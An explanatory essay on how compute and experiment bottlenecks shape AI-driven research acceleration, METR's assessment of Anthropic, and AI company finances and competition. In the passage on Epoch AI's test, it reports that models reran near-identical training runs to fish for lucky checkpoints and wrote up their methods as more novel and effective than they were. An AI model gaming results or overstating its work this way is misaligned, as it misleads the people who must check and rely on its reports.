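Research needs more than thinking. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas but no extra equipment won't make ten times as many discoveries, because most of the new ideas will have to wait to be tested. Economic models of such shortages show how the same amount of machine thinking could transform one field and barely affect another.

### Ideas get harder to find

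Results have grown more slowly than research effort for a long time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures this. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping to that schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since chips kept improving at about the same rate, research productivity, which the paper defines as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, fell roughly 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, the paper finds that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

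Those returns are diminishing but nowhere near a plateau. An 18-fold increase in research effort was enough to keep chip density doubling every two years for 43 years, which made chips about three million times denser. Each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before.

If machines suddenly doubled the world's research effort, progress would at first be twice as fast. But if research productivity falls because researchers use up the easier ideas, productivity would also fall twice as fast. Effort would then have to double every six or seven years to maintain the new pace. Even a very successful one-off increase in thinking could therefore look disappointing a decade later.

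### Thinking and experiments

A shortage of some other input can hold back results much more abruptly. Suppose research output Y depends equally on thinking T and experiments E, and all three start at 1. A standard formula in economics is

Y = (0.5 × Tʳ + 0.5 × Eʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

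Y = 2/(1/T + 1/E)

A project might take six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. If the thinking became a thousand times faster, it would take about four hours, but the experiments would still take six months, so output would only double.

If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(T × E), and a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output about 32-fold. Researchers can then always replace some experiments with more thinking, for example by simulating a chemical before making it or getting more out of data they already have.

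| Thinking, with experiments unchanged | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| × 10 | × 1.8 | × 3.2 | × 4.3 |
| × 100 | × 2.0 | × 10 | × 30 |
| × 1,000 | × 2.0 | × 32 | × 266 |

The three columns are nearly the same for a doubling of thinking, so modest increases provide very little information about σ. The differences become obvious only when thinking has grown at least tenfold.

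In the first column, 1% more thinking adds 0.5% to output at the start, but only about 0.001% after thinking has increased a thousandfold. Extra experiments become more valuable. Doubling them would add a third to output at the start, but would double it after the increase in thinking. The quality of the thinking hasn't changed, but there are too few experiments for it to work on.

### Weak links

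Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, calls inputs of this kind weak links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, argues that essential tasks that are hard to improve can limit growth, even if machines do everything else extremely well. For example, the US economy grew less than fourfold while chips became three million times denser, because faster computers give only limited help with growing food, building houses or caring for the sick.

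Weak links also make progress uneven over time. If AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Someone who studies a laboratory when half its work is automated might correctly find that faster thinking no longer helps, but the same laboratory could become much faster a few years later, when robots can run the experiments.

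Mathematics advanced first because it has few weak links. A proof needs no patients, equipment or permits, and a computer can check every step. A drug needs years of trials, and if its effect takes two years to appear, more thinking won't make it appear sooner. The surveyed scientists' growing backlog of untested hypotheses is what a weak-link model predicts.

Abundant machine thinking can therefore have high returns in mathematics but low returns in medicine. People would notice the low returns more, because their daily lives depend much more on medicine, energy and construction than on new theorems.

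### AI research as a test case

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. It needs experiments, but these are training runs, which need compute too. A chip that is running an AI system that does research can't test that system's ideas at the same time.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects this to hold back AI companies. A team with AI assistance can write code and fix failures in hours instead of days, but it still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test an idea. On this view, speeding up engineering mostly lengthens the wait for chips.

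The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

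METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

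The 80% figure implies that AI alone did not double the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

The 1.9-fold speed-up behind this, measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI, depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

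Much of the evidence also comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that results from the public models alone would also fit a single jump in ability with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

METR explains that Anthropic made its redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether experiments are holding Anthropic back. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

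### How much faster researchers work

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the overall pace suggests. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust the polls.

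Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter definition of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without AI and without getting tired. The extra hours would help with meetings, thinking and writing as well as with code. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Claude Mythos had produced a gain this large.

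Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the true gain from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the other half. If σ between coding and other work is 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

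8⁰·⁵ = 2.83

The result stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If σ is low, coding must have become much more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, researchers have moved into coding because it is so productive, and coding itself has sped up less.

Kwa's calculation is also evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's own job. Even instant coding would let researchers only double the time they spent on everything else. If every piece of work needed code and other effort in fixed proportions, they would then have needed only twice as much code, but they wrote eight times as much.

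That reasoning assumes people spend their time sensibly, but some of the extra code may be longer than necessary or barely useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and allowing for AI to help less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

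### What a doubling says about experiments

A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast doesn't make AI improve 2.5 times as fast, because compute is the other input. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress is proportional to

(researchers' speed)⁰·⁵⁵ × (compute)⁰·⁴⁵

This is the σ = 1 case with slightly unequal weights. The table compares it with σ = 0.5 at the same weights, assuming compute stays on its earlier trend.

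| Researchers' speed | Pace of progress if σ = 1 | Pace of progress if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.6 | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| × 2.5 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| × 4 | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| × 12 | × 3.9 | × 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | × 2.2 |

AI's contribution at Anthropic was about 1.7 by METR's central figures. This fits Kwa's estimate of 2.5 if σ is 1, and a fourfold gain just as well if σ is 0.5. Even the employees' twelvefold gain would be within METR's margin of error in the last column.

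If researchers are 2.5 times as fast and σ is 1, each further doubling of their speed will raise the pace by another 46%. But if they are already four times as fast and σ is 0.5, no amount of machine thinking could raise the pace by more than about another 30% unless compute also grew faster.

Forecasters who gave compute a large role underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd took Greenblatt's estimate that researchers had become 1.6 times as productive and concluded that AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasters may have been wrong about compute, but may also have underestimated how quickly researchers' productivity would grow.

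### Choosing better experiments

The two-input formula treats the number of experiments as fixed, but a good researcher learns more from each one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. A model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of compute on one H100 or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

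Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. With only eight problems, the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. If the 2.3 figure applied to a whole company, it would have the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. In the equal-weights example with σ = 0.5, unlimited thinking could then raise output at most 4.6-fold, instead of twofold. The gain at Anthropic is probably smaller, because the company already employs some of the best people at choosing experiments.

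Sherburn also found that this advantage in compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Both results can be right, because scores flatten as an attempt uses more compute. On the flat part of the curve, a model that scores only slightly higher can match an older result with far less compute. How fast progress appears therefore depends on the scale used, as it does with time horizons.

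Models do much worse when they have to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way to train a model after its first stage of training. The target was a recent human invention, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on one graphics chip, 75 times the limit in TasteVal.

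Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and benefited from lucky results. Their write-ups exaggerated how new and effective the methods were, so people would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time it saves.

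Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still fell short of the original result even though they had apparently seen the paper in training. Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

The target was hard because it was a published success. Most human researchers would also fail to match a good paper with one attempt and 3,000 hours of computing. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to people who hadn't read the paper. But repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score is a failure of judgement, which more chips would not fix.

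The two tests are compatible if models are good at working on problems that other people have chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes Claude as able to match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but far behind them in choosing goals. If so, part of the apparent shortage of compute is a shortage of good ideas, which better models could relieve.

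### Whether scarce compute would stop the acceleration

AI could speed up its own progress through a loop in which better models do more research, leading to better methods and then to even better models. People disagree about whether this loop would keep accelerating if the supply of chips did not.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views. Under those views, faster labour makes almost no difference unless compute also grows faster. At Anthropic, only the labour sped up, yet progress roughly doubled. This argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later, which he has always considered the most plausible version of the view.

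A toy model shows why the early evidence can't settle the matter. Suppose a company's compute stops growing and machines do all its research. Each time its methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Suppose also that the first doubling in efficiency takes a year, and that each later one takes 14% more research than the one before, as with Moore's law. The weights are Greenblatt's.

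| Doubling in efficiency | Months needed if σ = 1 | Months needed if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Third | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Fifth | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Tenth | 1.3 | 18 |

Progress speeds up at first in both columns. By the third doubling they still differ by only about two months, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. After that, one company's progress becomes explosive and the other's gradually slows. If the difficulty of improving AI methods rises much faster than it did for chips, by more than 46% per doubling, even the first company slows down.

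The last column is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because more efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training run needs a third as much compute as it did a year ago, the same chips can carry out three times as many such runs, so the supply of experiments grows even without more chips.

That helps less if the important experiments have to be large. Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), discusses methods that work well only with a lot of compute. In his invented example, a method called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. An attempt in TasteVal has a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOP, so a researcher working at that scale might reject the method because the gain is so small. A company whose compute had stopped growing would also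 miss any methods that become useful only at scales it can't reach.

Davidson expects this to slow the loop only slightly. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, when their training runs are only a little larger than before. If compute grew fivefold a year and the benefit in his example grew steadily with scale, that benefit would rise by only about 5% in three months. Most of the progress that companies measure over that time must therefore come from better methods, and this progress could continue without more compute. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data needed to check this.

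Optimists can also point to recent history. *METR Time Horizons* notes that reinforcement learning made time horizons grow faster in 2024 and 2025 without making compute costs grow faster. If companies can discover more methods like that, abilities depend less on compute than people used to think. But one such discovery doesn't guarantee another, and Ord's objection that the early gains from reinforcement learning took unusually little compute applies here too. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which METR's November data did not yet show.

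METR's tentative finding that no serious shortage was coming in the next 12 months also covered compute for experiments, though METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Compute is still growing, and Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would raise research output 1.6-fold a year even if researchers got no faster. A shortage is more likely to matter once limits on chips and money slow that growth.

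The next doubling of researchers' speed should be more informative than the last. If σ is 1 and researchers are now 2.5 times as fast, the doubling would raise AI's contribution from about 1.7 to 2.4. If σ is 0.5 and they are now four times as fast, the contribution would rise only to 1.9. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need a much better measure of its researchers' speed than informal polls and lines of code.

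## Whether the spending earns its cost and who captures the gains

Faster research helps an AI company only if customers eventually pay for the results. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, ahead of a public share offering, and the press reported OpenAI's third-quarter figures in November.

### The accounts

The table combines Anthropic's results from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* with OpenAI's figures from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

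| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

Anthropic's $7 billion revenue lead over OpenAI is approximate because the two companies have counted revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

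Anthropic's loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but its costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, and its costs rose by about $4.9 billion, excluding the donation charge.

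Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.73 in the third.

In the earlier formula, where value is proportional to Cᵏ, Anthropic's growth between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 gives a k of about 2. The latest quarter gives about 0.7. Both figures include the effects of everything else that raised sales, such as better methods and customers who had learned to use the product. In the latest quarter, Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than usual. Even so, revenue rose by $5.4 billion while spending on compute rose by $4.3 billion.

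Anthropic's commitments are more worrying than its loss. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute, with about $70 billion due in the next 12 months. Over that time, it would take in $68 billion if revenue stopped growing, about $87 billion if revenue grew 10% a quarter, and about $195 billion at the latest growth rate. It also has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so next year's bills look manageable.

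Whether Anthropic can cover its commitments in later years depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. For example, it can end a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

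Justifying Anthropic's share price is harder than paying for its compute. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, in the newsletter econjared, calculates that a $2 trillion valuation requires annual revenue to grow from $68 billion to $519 billion within five years, or about 50% a year. Anthropic's revenue has just grown by almost 50% in a quarter, but few companies of its size have sustained that annual rate for five years. Investors could therefore lose a lot of money even if the compute pays for itself.

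### The companies that build the data centres

The big cloud companies spend far more than the AI developers. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. That was more than twice as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. A data centre earns money for years after the company pays for it, so this shortfall isn't a loss.

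Cloud sales are growing quickly, but the spending is much larger than the added sales. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in a year to $46 billion a quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is about $52 billion a year in extra sales. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. One year of investment therefore costs more than four years of those extra sales, before counting electricity and staff. This comparison is harsh, since the investment also covers warehouses and many of the new data centres haven't opened yet.

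Finance.ua reports that Alphabet's managers acknowledge that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Alphabet could therefore earn less if people use these products instead of ordinary search, even if the products are better.

The cloud companies' income also depends on the AI developers' success. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Both companies have invested in Anthropic and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If Anthropic's growth stalled, they could lose sales while their shares in it fell in value.

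### Losses from models that all pay

A year's accounts combine the income from existing models with the cost of developing the next ones, so a company can lose money every year even if every model is a good investment. For example, if each model earns twice its cost, all of it a year later, and each year's model costs ten times as much as the last, the income from one model covers only a fifth of the cost of the next.

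| Year | Income from last year's model | Cost of this year's model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 3 | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
| 4, if costs keep growing | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | −$800 billion |
| 4, if costs stop growing | $200 billion | $100 billion | +$100 billion |

If the company holds its budget at $100 billion in the fourth year, it makes enough to cover its $89 billion in earlier losses. In general, if each model earns m times its cost and costs grow by a factor of g each year, the company makes a profit only when m is greater than g.

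But bad investments can produce almost the same yearly losses, so an investor who saw only those totals could hardly tell them from good ones. If each model earned back only half its cost, the losses in the second and third years would be $9.5 billion and $95 billion, instead of $8 billion and $80 billion.

Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough estimate of m. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, the company kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue after marketing, partner fees and the cost of serving customers. That comes to nearly $11 billion. The figures in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* imply that research and development cost about $9.7 billion in the same six months, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. If the models that earned the $11 billion came from the previous year's research, m is about 5.5 and g is about 5. Because the two are close, Anthropic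 should have come close to breaking even, and it did.

The one-year delay is a guess. With a shorter delay, the models would have cost more to develop and m would be lower, but g would be lower too.

OpenAI's loss is harder to interpret because so many people use ChatGPT for free. Only 8.5% of its weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Part of the loss is therefore the cost of answering everyone else's questions, not an investment in the next model. OpenAI hopes advertising will help cover that cost. If it doesn't, slower growth in training costs may not be enough to make the company profitable.

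### How long a model keeps earning

The profit in the example's fourth year depends on customers continuing to buy last year's model, and sceptics doubt that they would. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If the company has to repeat its research every half-year just to keep its customers, that research is a running cost. On the figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic would then keep about 6 cents of each dollar of revenue, before general overheads.

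The 80% figure doesn't prove that old models become worthless so quickly, because many customers who switch to a better Anthropic model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. A better test is whether a company's revenue falls when its new models disappoint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's models disappointed in the third quarter, when users disliked several of them and OpenAI's were impressive. This slowed Anthropic's revenue growth, but its revenue still rose by 47%.

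Falling prices also shorten the time in which a model earns most of its revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, prices halve about every four months. A model that sold the same number of tokens every month at the market price would earn a lifetime total of about six times its opening monthly revenue.

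That estimate is too pessimistic for the leading models. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by only 20% in September, and customers have been buying many more tokens as prices fall. The estimate may be about right for a model that several rivals have already matched.

Sceptics also point to the slowdown in Anthropic's growth, from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, both very large customers, have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, and that many companies now limit how much their engineers spend on AI. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products might be nearing saturation.

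Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute because demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, which is evidence against a shortage of customers. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But the survey ended in July, before the slowdown, and budgets can change quickly if the promised savings don't appear.

### Whether one company is winning

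Anthropic and OpenAI each increased their revenue by nearly half in the same quarter, unlike the firms in the earlier contest for a fixed prize. Their combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to $27 billion, so customers are evidently buying much more AI, not just switching between suppliers.

The cloud market shows the same pattern. In February 2026 the analyst Gil Luria said the four biggest builders see AI compute as "the next winner-take-all or winner-takes-most market" (Day and Bang, 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*). By the third quarter, Amazon's cloud sales were growing 39% a year and Microsoft's 48%.

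Anthropic took the lead among AI developers from OpenAI this year, but OpenAI has since recovered with better models and aggressive price cuts. Daily use of Codex, its programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August. Yeni Şafak also reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has offered the best paid model for long.

Competition has not turned AI into a commodity priced close to the cost of supply, either. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Its models there must have cost at least twice as much per token, on average, as all the others. Many buyers apparently use cheap models for easy work and pay much more when quality matters.

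So far, frontier AI looks like a market with a few large companies whose products differ. A modest lead in quality brings in a lot of revenue while it lasts, but it hasn't driven the other companies out.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model that matched the best paid ones would limit what any leading developer could charge. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag using a fixed version of a test index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the time from when a proprietary model first scored as high to the day the open model's weights became available.

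| Open-weight model | Days behind on release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

Most of the lags are between two and six months, and they grow after an open-weight model's release until a better one appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

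Other measures give longer lags. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months this year, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz likewise argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and puts it about six months behind.

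A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because the gap also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a Mozilla report that estimates open-weight models are 4.4 months behind in time horizon, the length of task a model can handle. If the leaders' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an open-weight model that far behind can handle tasks only 43% as long as theirs. If their horizon doubled every 7.2 months, the same lag would put the figure at 65%.

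### Why a big spender's lead might shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing technical returns will erode the lead of whoever spends the most. They start from a scaling law close to Hoffmann's, in which C is training compute and L is the loss:

L = 1,070/C⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

They then compare a leader with a follower whose budget stays at $1,000. Both start with enough money for about 10²⁰ operations. Each year, chips improve to deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective, so even the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The table shows the part of the loss above the floor of 1.7.

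| Years after an equal start | Leader's budget | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. By the end, the leader has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, while the follower keeps catching up. With the less favourable exponent from Kaplan's law, Gundlach and colleagues find that the difference peaks after about 10 years.

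But the ratio in the last column never stops growing. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to the avoidable loss, the leader's model could complete tasks seven times as long as the follower's after ten years and 19 times as long after fifteen. Customers who want short answers would soon have no reason to pay extra for the leader's model, while those who want a month of unsupervised work would have more reason every year.

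*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score. If a measure has no maximum and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). In the toy model, ability equals log C, which grows faster, so the leader's advantage in ability keeps widening.

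In chess, the best engines keep gaining strength from more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. A stronger engine helps against other engines but is of no use to someone who only wants to beat people. Fogelson and colleagues add that their result doesn't cover winner-take-all rewards, because these go to the best model however small its lead.

### Testing the model against the present gap

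In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the follower's lag behind the leader keeps growing even as the difference in loss shrinks. In year ten, the follower reaches the level the leader had reached after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The short, steady lag of open-weight models therefore means that the companies behind them are increasing their budgets too, and doesn't confirm the prediction that followers catch up.

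If a rival's budget grows as fast as the leader's but stays smaller, its lag stays constant. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, a rival with about 40% of the leader's training budget would be four months behind, and one with a tenth would be more than ten months behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, is surprised that the leaders' advantage hasn't grown, given how much more compute they have (quoted by 4o4-ai). Open-weight developers must be getting part of their progress from sources other than compute.

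One likely source is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the whole explanation. OnlyCFO reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue this year came from companies that broke its rules of use, and believes most of them were distilling its models. That would be roughly $2 billion from customers who were helping to reduce Anthropic's lead.

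A fairer test of the theory is what someone can run on a small, fixed budget. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, but the best one that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 chips. These results show how far models run on a small budget trail the leader today, but only repeated measurements could show whether the gap is closing.

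### What could protect a lead

The scarcity of chips is one protection against competition from open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, but serving it to millions of customers takes a lot of hardware, and companies that booked that hardware early have an advantage. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for the use of Nvidia chips.

Because of the shortage, much of the money also goes to suppliers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar it earned on compute and infrastructure. It spent another 19 cents on sales and marketing, which includes the fees of the cloud companies that resell its models. Customers also gain because they now pay much less for the same work, but that saving does not appear in an AI company's accounts.

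Lock-in could also protect a lead by making it hard for customers to leave. The business customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. More than half of its large customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A company that uses several of these products in its daily work will probably find it harder to switch.

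But a customer that spends nine times as much with Anthropic can still leave. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue and that many customers have no long-term contract. Meta and Microsoft, unlike most companies, can also build their own tools.

The strongest protection against rivals would be AI that speeds up its owner's research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic plans to have its models improve their successors and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If one company's research moves twice as fast as its rivals', it makes a year of their progress in six months, so its lead grows by six months of their progress in that time.

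Secrecy would make such a lead last longer. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, everybody benefits from better methods, so the follower's avoidable loss halves every 3.3 years. If the leader kept every new method secret and the follower gained only from cheaper chips, the loss would take about 13 years to halve. The gap would still close eventually on a test with a maximum score, but a competitor might go out of business first.

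Public models show no sign of a runaway lead yet. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, but over that time the lag of open-weight models has, if anything, shortened, and OpenAI has regained ground. These comparisons include only released models, so a company that kept its best models for its own researchers could be pulling away without outsiders being able to measure it.
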